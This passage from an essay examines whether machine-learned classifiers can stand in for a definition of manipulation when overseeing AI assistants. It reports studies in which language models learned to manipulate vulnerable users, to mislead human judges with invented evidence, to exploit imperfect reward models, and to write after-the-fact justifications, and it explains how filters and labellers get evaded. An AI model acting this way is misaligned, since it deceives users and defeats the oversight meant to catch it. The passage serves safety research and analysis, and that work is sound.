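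But a language model is a poor stand-in for the outsider, because its developers trained it on a huge amount of human writing. This includes complaints about pushy salesmen, advice to people with controlling partners, and novels in which a character realises that a friend has been using her. The model learned to predict these texts, which were shaped by people's evaluations. Before a developer fine-tunes it on 5,000 labelled conversations, it can already continue a sentence such as "That was a rotten trick, because". Kirchin doesn't even allow his outsider to draw on similar concepts of her own.

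The model's training has given it a great deal of information about what people object to, whether or not it cares about anything or understands why they object to manipulation. If it does well on new conversations, we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it has found a pattern in how people influence each other or learned to predict what people disapprove of.

### A thousand cases without an error

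Accuracy on a test is also limited evidence about cases outside the test. If a classifier's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no mistakes on 1,000 independently chosen cases is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A developer whose classifier gets all 1,000 right can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. That would be an excellent result, but a service that handles a million conversations a day could still make about 3,000 mistakes daily.

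The limit is looser for manipulative conversations, which matter most. If only 50 of the 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the developer has seen the classifier recognise manipulation only 50 times. Repeating the calculation with 50 in place of 1,000 shows that the classifier might still miss almost 6% of manipulative conversations.

These figures are also valid only if the labels are correct and future conversations come from the same source as the test. Suppose that 1 conversation in 5,000 involves a trick that the classifier can't recognise. A test of 1,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of missing the trick. If the trick becomes more common next year, the classifier's error rate will rise, and the earlier test result won't reflect that.

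A change of setting could have the same effect. Väyrynen discusses the phrase "a good philosopher". A hiring committee might decide that clarity and originality matter more than rigour and care. Someone who knows which candidates that committee considers good then has a decent chance of picking out others, but another committee might weigh the qualities differently. Similarly, a classifier trained on one bank's conversations could learn how much emotional pressure that bank's labellers tolerate. The pattern in their verdicts would be real, but it might not hold for conversations between a parent and a child.

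No sample can establish that a classifier is right about all *possible* cases, because nobody can draw cases at random from everything that could happen. A definition has the same problem, even if it is short. But if people understand why a definition gives the verdicts it does, they can look for cases where the reason fails, as Cohen did when he used the camping trip against Noggle. This is much harder to do with a classifier that has 10 billion weights.

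### A test that would separate the views

An experiment could provide better evidence by making a language model more like a real outsider. Researchers would train two models of the same size from scratch, one on ordinary writing and the other on ordinary writing with the evaluative language removed. They would remove words like "unfair" and "sneaky", as well as passages in which people complain, apologise or take offence.

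They would then train both models on the same labelled conversations, with full descriptions of what each person knew, wanted and intended. The conversations would include lies, flattery, false urgency and innocent exchanges, but no guilt trips or nagging. They would then test whether the models could tell guilt trips from fair reproaches, and nagging from reasonable reminders. Leaving out whole kinds of manipulation matters because a model trained on every kind could learn separate clues for each without finding anything that connected them.

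| Model trained on ordinary writing | Model trained without evaluative language | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the new kinds | Recognises them about as well | A descriptive pattern connects the different kinds |
| Recognises the new kinds | Does much worse | The connection depends on evaluation, or on something else the researchers removed |
| Fails | Fails | The kinds are only loosely related, or the models are too weak |

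The second result would be the hardest to interpret, because deleting every quarrel from a model's training text also deletes much of what it could have learned about beliefs and motives. The researchers would need to check that both models were equally good at neutral questions, such as what a character in a story thinks is in a box. They should also repeat the experiment with a concept that is hard to define but isn't evaluative, perhaps *explanation*. If the filtered model did just as badly with explanations, its failure with manipulation would be no evidence that it failed because manipulation is an evaluative concept. This control responds to Väyrynen's argument that many neutral concepts can't be fully captured by description either.

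Success by the filtered model would be more informative than failure. Failure could always be due to too small a model or too few examples, though this explanation would become less convincing if the gap between the two models stayed the same as both grew. Success would show that a learner with very little access to people's evaluations could learn the concept from one kind of manipulation and apply it to another, which McDowell's outsider supposedly can't do. It would also count against the view that thick concepts can't be split into a description and an evaluation, because Roberts argues that anyone who holds this view is committed to shapelessness.

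Some evaluative content would probably survive the filtering. Words like "promise", "friend" and "insult" carry information about how people think they should treat each other, and a model might learn nothing about people from a text without such words. A defender of shapelessness could therefore question a narrow success, but the result would be harder to dismiss if the model did equally well after stricter filtering.

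Existing studies come close to only parts of this design. Shen and colleagues applied a detector based on film dialogue to conversations with a chatbot, a change of setting like the one the test requires. But the detector ran on GPT-4o, which was trained on ordinary writing, and they didn't compare its scores with anyone's judgement of whether the chatbot had manipulated people. Guarini's small networks were closer to being outsiders, since they were trained only on moral cases and not on novels or advice columns. However, they classified moral cases in general, so they provide no evidence about whether a system trained on lies and flattery would recognise a guilt trip.

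## What can go wrong when a classifier replaces a definition

A classifier that nearly always agrees with people's labels can seem as good as a definition. A company might then treat whatever the classifier flags as manipulation, and use its outputs to train an assistant, report on the assistant's safety and answer complaints. High accuracy on a test doesn't show that the classifier is suitable for any of these uses.

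### How training can concentrate a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to send persuasive messages without manipulating anyone. The assistant drafts 1,000 messages, and 100 of them are manipulative. A classifier blocks 95 of those and 45 of the honest ones, which leaves 860 messages, 5 of them manipulative. If the assistant chose one of the 860 at random, the chance that it was manipulative would be about 0.6%.

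But the developer rewards the assistant for messages that persuade, so the assistant comes to pick from the most persuasive ones that passed. If the top ten include the 5 manipulative messages the classifier missed, the share of manipulative messages rises from 0.6% to 50%, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

This example assumes that the manipulative messages are unusually persuasive. Many wouldn't be, judging by Akbulut and colleagues' finding that the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed. But training keeps only the tricks that succeed, so a few effective ones are enough for the example to hold.

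Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimizes against an imperfect model of people's preferences. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller models to predict the gold model's preferences, optimized responses against the smaller models, and then scored those responses with the gold model. As they optimized harder, the gold score first rose and then fell.

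In the simplest method, called *best-of-n*, a system drafts *n* responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. The gold score then closely followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the system would ordinarily write, while α and β depend on the smaller model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, or about 148 drafts. Beyond that, extra drafts make the chosen response worse. Under reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system itself, the gold score followed a different formula but also rose and then fell.

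Ordinary random noise would not explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scorers would still improve the gold score, though by less than the smaller model's scores indicated. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors were not of this kind. A manipulation classifier's errors probably wouldn't be either, because a message that seems sincere may escape detection for the same reason that it persuades people.

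Their experiments concerned the general quality of responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied manipulation directly by training a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and the model behaved normally with nearly everyone else.

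The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a ticket-booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which seems harder to detect. In some other tasks, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little. These results show how a filter can change the form of manipulation without ending it, though real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones.

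Training directly on people's preferences, with no separate model to score responses, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used as rewards, concludes that whether a system exploits a checker's mistake depends on whether the system can reach the outputs that trigger it. In one study it covers, the training reward rose by 8.37 while performance on new problems barely changed. In another, training on maths problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the system settled on worthless outputs that a judge accepted.

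Some of a classifier's mistakes may go unexploited because the system rarely finds them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run in which a system produced only 5 responses of the kinds being tracked in 76,800 attempts, and none of those kinds became common. This is limited reassurance when the mistakes are about manipulation, because language models have been trained on a great deal of manipulative writing and can probably produce many forms of it without much searching.

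Collecting more labels helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the real improvement a system can get from learned preferences grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made between responses and *K* limits how far the system may move from its starting point. If *K* is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this quantity by only 22%. If *K* grows much faster than ln *M*, the system starts to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting *K* according to the amount of data. They also used a large model in place of people and studied general quality, so a developer would have to measure the right limit for manipulation.

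The best remedy is to limit how far training goes and to check what it selects. An auditor who read 100 of the 860 messages, chosen at random, would have a 54% chance of missing all 5 manipulative ones, but she would see all 5 if she read the 10 most persuasive messages.

### When the system persuades the people who label it

Checking the selected messages works only if the auditor can recognise manipulation. A skilful manipulator leaves people feeling fairly treated, so labellers may be most likely to approve the worst messages.

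Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this problem when people judged only correctness. They trained language models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge each computer program, and earned more for judging correctly. They approved the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after the training than before, although it was hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after the training, up from 41.0%.

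Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or carefully chosen evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

Wen and colleagues could measure the damage because they knew the correct answers, which people who label manipulation usually don't. Suppose 100 conversations are manipulative, labellers recognise 60 of them, and a classifier flags the same 60. Measured against the labels, the classifier has found every case, but it has missed 40. If a later version of the assistant fools the labellers more often, the company's figures will show manipulation falling.

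AI systems can now outdo very persuasive people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with people, including elite competitive debaters. Compared with a chat about something else, a chat about a policy moved people's views about 14 points on a 100-point scale when it was with an AI and about 8 points when it was with a debater. AI also raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

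Persuading people isn't the same as manipulating them, and much of what the AI systems told people was true. But people couldn't tell when it wasn't, which is more worrying for labelling. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. So a company that asked users whether its assistant had misled them could get reassuring answers even if the assistant had.

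Annotators who read other people's conversations have some protection from manipulation. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about its annotators, so it can't tailor its approach to one annotator's weaknesses. But it can still learn what works on most people, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

Giving labellers more time and information should protect them better. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it, but was still as persuasive as they were. A developer could similarly give labellers a conversation in short pieces, without a time limit, along with a record of what was true and what goal the assistant had.

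A developer could also ask some users to judge the conversation again months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who felt well advised at the time might judge the conversation differently once its effect had worn off. But she might also have forgotten most of it, so the later answers would be useful mainly for estimating how much the immediate labels miss.

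### When one contested reading becomes a fact

Labellers can disagree even when nobody has misled them, as the two who read the chatbot's warning about Victor's boiler did. A classifier that returns only "manipulative" or "not manipulative" can match only one of their labels.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out the meaning. In one of their examples, a new law prohibited school library books that depicted "sex acts", and an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find them. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides that classifying it required a judgment.

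The choice of labellers can have a large effect on a company's figures. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations. Everyone would call 100 of them manipulative, and another 400 contain vivid but accurate warnings like Victor's. Six of the company's ten labellers object to such warnings, so a majority vote puts the rate of manipulation at 5%. If the company had replaced two of those six with people who accept the warnings, the rate would be 1%. A reader who saw only "1%" would think it measured the assistant alone, but it also depends on who did the labelling.

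Social scientists have met this difficulty when measuring thick concepts such as well-being. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) cites Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian's observation that researchers often try to avoid disputes about such a concept by turning it into a technical term. Some intelligence researchers, for instance, replace "intelligence" with a statistical factor that accounts for people's tendency to do well or badly across many mental tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that somebody still has to decide which abilities matter and what the results are for, and that these decisions involve values.

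Gur-Arieh and colleagues borrow the phrase "descriptive masquerade" from the philosopher Rowan Bell for concepts that seem purely descriptive but depend partly on a value judgment. A "manipulation score" could hide a value judgment in this way. Researchers may need a technical term, which is fine if they define it openly and use it consistently. The problem starts when a company measures manipulation in the technical sense and then tells the public that its assistant isn't manipulative in the ordinary sense.

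A written definition also favours one reading, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that choosing a single reading is often necessary. But if a definition counts all frightening sales messages as manipulative, anyone can read it and argue that it is too strict, while a classifier trained on majority votes may follow the same rule without anyone noticing.

Agreement between models doesn't remove the worry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of language models applied the rules that Anthropic uses to train its models. In 85% of scenarios, the panel disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters saw this as inconsistency that clearer rules could reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that it may reflect a real moral choice, and that unanimity would be more troubling because it would hide the choice. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't establish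 how often such choices affect anyone.

The simplest remedy is to report the range, for example "between 1% and 5%, depending on whether accurate but frightening sales messages count." This is barely longer than a single figure and shows readers what the dispute is about.

### A score that nobody can argue with

Suppose Ana complains that her bank's assistant scared her into moving her savings, and the bank replies that a classifier scored the conversation 0.31 for manipulation, below its limit of 0.5. Because the score comes without reasons, she can't say which fact the bank got wrong or argue that it gave too little weight to her request for time to think. The bank would have the same problem if a regulator fined it because another classifier scored the conversation 0.83.

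European law takes a different approach. Franklin and colleagues quote the version of Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the final text. Roughly, it prohibits an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision.
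3. They cause someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is likely to cause, someone significant harm.

The parties can argue about each condition. The bank might admit that its assistant invented a threat and that Ana would otherwise have kept her old account, but claim that she lost only £15 in interest. She might reply that the new account exposed all her savings to a risk she had always avoided. An official could then decide whether this was significant harm and explain why, and a court could examine the explanation.

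The ban's conditions do not formally define manipulation. The first uses the word "manipulative", and people have to judge what counts as "appreciably" or "significant". Franklin and colleagues think the law needs clearer terms, but their own proposals show how hard it is to supply them. They suggest that an informed decision must, among other things, be made without manipulation. If manipulative techniques are then defined as those that impair informed decisions, the definitions are circular. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban also set out conditions and leave particular cases to judgment.

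The law can work without a formal definition because particular people are responsible for applying its words and answer for the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that institutions that settle what a term means usually follow known procedures, give traceable reasoning, and allow appeals. A model's classification typically lacks these safeguards.

The legal approach has its own problems. Courts can't review a million conversations a day, and a ban that requires significant harm doesn't cover an assistant that manipulates someone into wasting £5. Franklin and colleagues also worry about influence on people's preferences that affects their behaviour only much later, when it may be hard to connect the two.

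A company could instead ask a language model to write reasons for its verdicts. Ana could then dispute those reasons, but they might not be what produced the verdict. Williams and colleagues found that after training on user feedback, their models wrote reasoning that justified whatever the training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the conversation. A model that judges other models might likewise produce a plausible justification after the fact.

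If the judge's output cites a false deadline as the reason a message is manipulative, the bank or the regulator can test that reason by making the deadline true, leaving everything else alone and running the judge again. If the score hardly changes, the deadline wasn't the reason, or at least not an important one. For verdicts with serious consequences, the best remedy is to treat the score as grounds for an investigation and require a person to state which facts and standard support the decision.

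### When norms and systems change each other

A classifier trained this year will reflect what this year's labellers accept. If people later decide that a charity shouldn't send free pens to make donors feel indebted, a classifier that learned to label this acceptable will continue to do so. Its developer may not notice, because the classifier's accuracy on its original test set won't change.

The system can also change the people whose judgments it learns from. Suppose labellers rate the emotional pressure in a message from 0 to 100, and call the message manipulative if its rating is more than 10 points above what they are used to. They are used to 10, so the limit is 20. Companies train their assistants to be as persuasive as the limit allows, and before long everyone is used to 20. When the developers retrain the classifier on new labels, the limit rises to 30. After five rounds it is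 70, and the classifier accepts messages that would have shocked the first labellers.

These numbers are invented, and real people wouldn't adapt so completely. Some might object more strongly as pressure became more common, which would lower the limit. But the example shows why frequent retraining doesn't fully solve the problem. Retraining matches the classifier to people's current standards, even when approved systems have weakened those standards.

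Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two processes that could make matters worse. In *interpretive lock-in*, an early reading of a term becomes the default because people keep reusing a model's labels. In *monoculture*, many systems interpret a term the same way because they are built on the same few models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a similar process, in which a benchmark and the models built to do well on it reinforce each other. For example, if an influential test of manipulation left out flattery, developers would have little reason to reduce it, and later researchers might copy the test to keep their results comparable.

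We don't know how fast any of this would happen, since these are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of people's standards over time. Akbulut and colleagues give a reason to avoid a single worldwide standard. They found significant differences between countries in their experiments on manipulation, and warn that results from one region may not hold in another.

The best remedy is to keep a fixed set of old conversations and have new people label it every year or two. Suppose one panel marks 120 of 1,000 conversations as manipulative, and five years later another panel marks 80 of those and no others. The developer can then examine the 40 on which they differ. The new panel may have a good reason for not marking them, such as that everyone now knows an assistant's "last chance" means nothing. If its members can say only that every assistant talks like that, the developer should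 hesitate before relaxing the standard.

### Combining classifiers with other safeguards

Each remedy addresses only part of the problem, so a developer will probably need to combine them. Four designs seem most promising, but each still leaves some risks unaddressed.

| Design | What it mainly helps with | What it mainly leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Structural limits with learned labels | Training that exploits the classifier's mistakes | Influence through unprotected routes, and disputes about which states to protect |
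| A classifier used for testing but not for reward | Training that exploits the classifier's mistakes | Misled labellers, contested readings and changing norms |
| Labels that keep disagreement | One reading presented as fact | Misled labellers, and training that exploits mistakes |
| Appeal to a person | Scores without reasons, and outdated standards | Manipulation that nobody notices |

*Structural limits with learned labels* would combine a path-specific objective with a classifier. In the example of Ana's savings, the alarming message scored highest under the ordinary objective, so if the classifier is the only safeguard and misses that message, training will favour sending it. Under the path-specific objective, the comparison of interest rates scored highest, so the assistant would gain nothing by sending the alarming message even if the classifier missed it.

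The classifier would still have to catch other kinds of influence, such as false statements about the accounts, and the system would still gain from exploiting its mistakes there. The developer would also have to estimate how much each message achieved by alarming Ana. If a learned model made that estimate, the system could learn to exploit that model's mistakes too. For a system with a narrow job, this is still the best of the four designs to use during training, because it removes part of the incentive to manipulate instead of relying on the classifier to catch every attempt.

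*Using a classifier only for testing* means that its score never affects the assistant's reward. *DACE* (2026), a paper on making language models safer, takes this approach. One model learns to write test prompts and declares which strategy each prompt uses. An independent classifier checks the declarations, but its verdict isn't part of the reward. If it were, the model could learn to exploit the classifier's blind spots, which the check is meant to reveal. Keeping the classifier out of the reward prevents this, though its errors still make the measurement less precise.

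The separation is easy to erode. A company that trains 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best test score is using best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 20. With the invented values used earlier, the true score would improve up to about 148 versions, so choosing among 20 would still help. But the real turning point could come much sooner, and every round of testing and repair adds to the selection. A company can guard against this by keeping a second set of human labels that it uses only once, just before release.

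*Keeping disagreement* means recording how many people, and which groups, object to a message. The classifier might predict that 60% of labellers would call Victor's conversation manipulative, mainly because they object to frightening customers. A company could then allow such messages in a carbon monoxide campaign and forbid them in advertisements for face cream.

The company still has to decide what share of people must object before it blocks a message. If it sets the threshold at 30%, it will block some useful warnings. At 70%, a large minority will have to put up with messages they consider manipulative. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, since labellers will also agree when a message has fooled them all.

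Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a cheaper way to find borderline cases. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and people review the case if the verdicts differ. This finds cases where the model's verdict depends on the policy's wording, which may not be the cases people disagree about. A model could give the same verdict on Victor's conversation under every paraphrase, even though the labellers remained divided.

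*Appeal to a person* works best when the classifier has wrongly flagged something. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and the classifier flags 1% of them. Reviewing all 10,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people working full time. If companies and users appealed only 2% of the flags, four or five people could review the appeals. Their written decisions would build a record of cases for later reviewers to follow or criticise. New kinds of complaint would also give the developer an early sign that people's standards were changing.

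People can't complain about manipulation they haven't noticed, though. Ana may never report the invented scare if she still believes there was a thief. The company would therefore also need to review some conversations that nobody had flagged or complained about. If 1 in 1,000 of those is manipulative, a random sample of 200 will probably include none. Reviewers would do better to start with conversations in which the assistant got what its owner wanted, such as those after which customers moved their money, and check whether what it told them was true.
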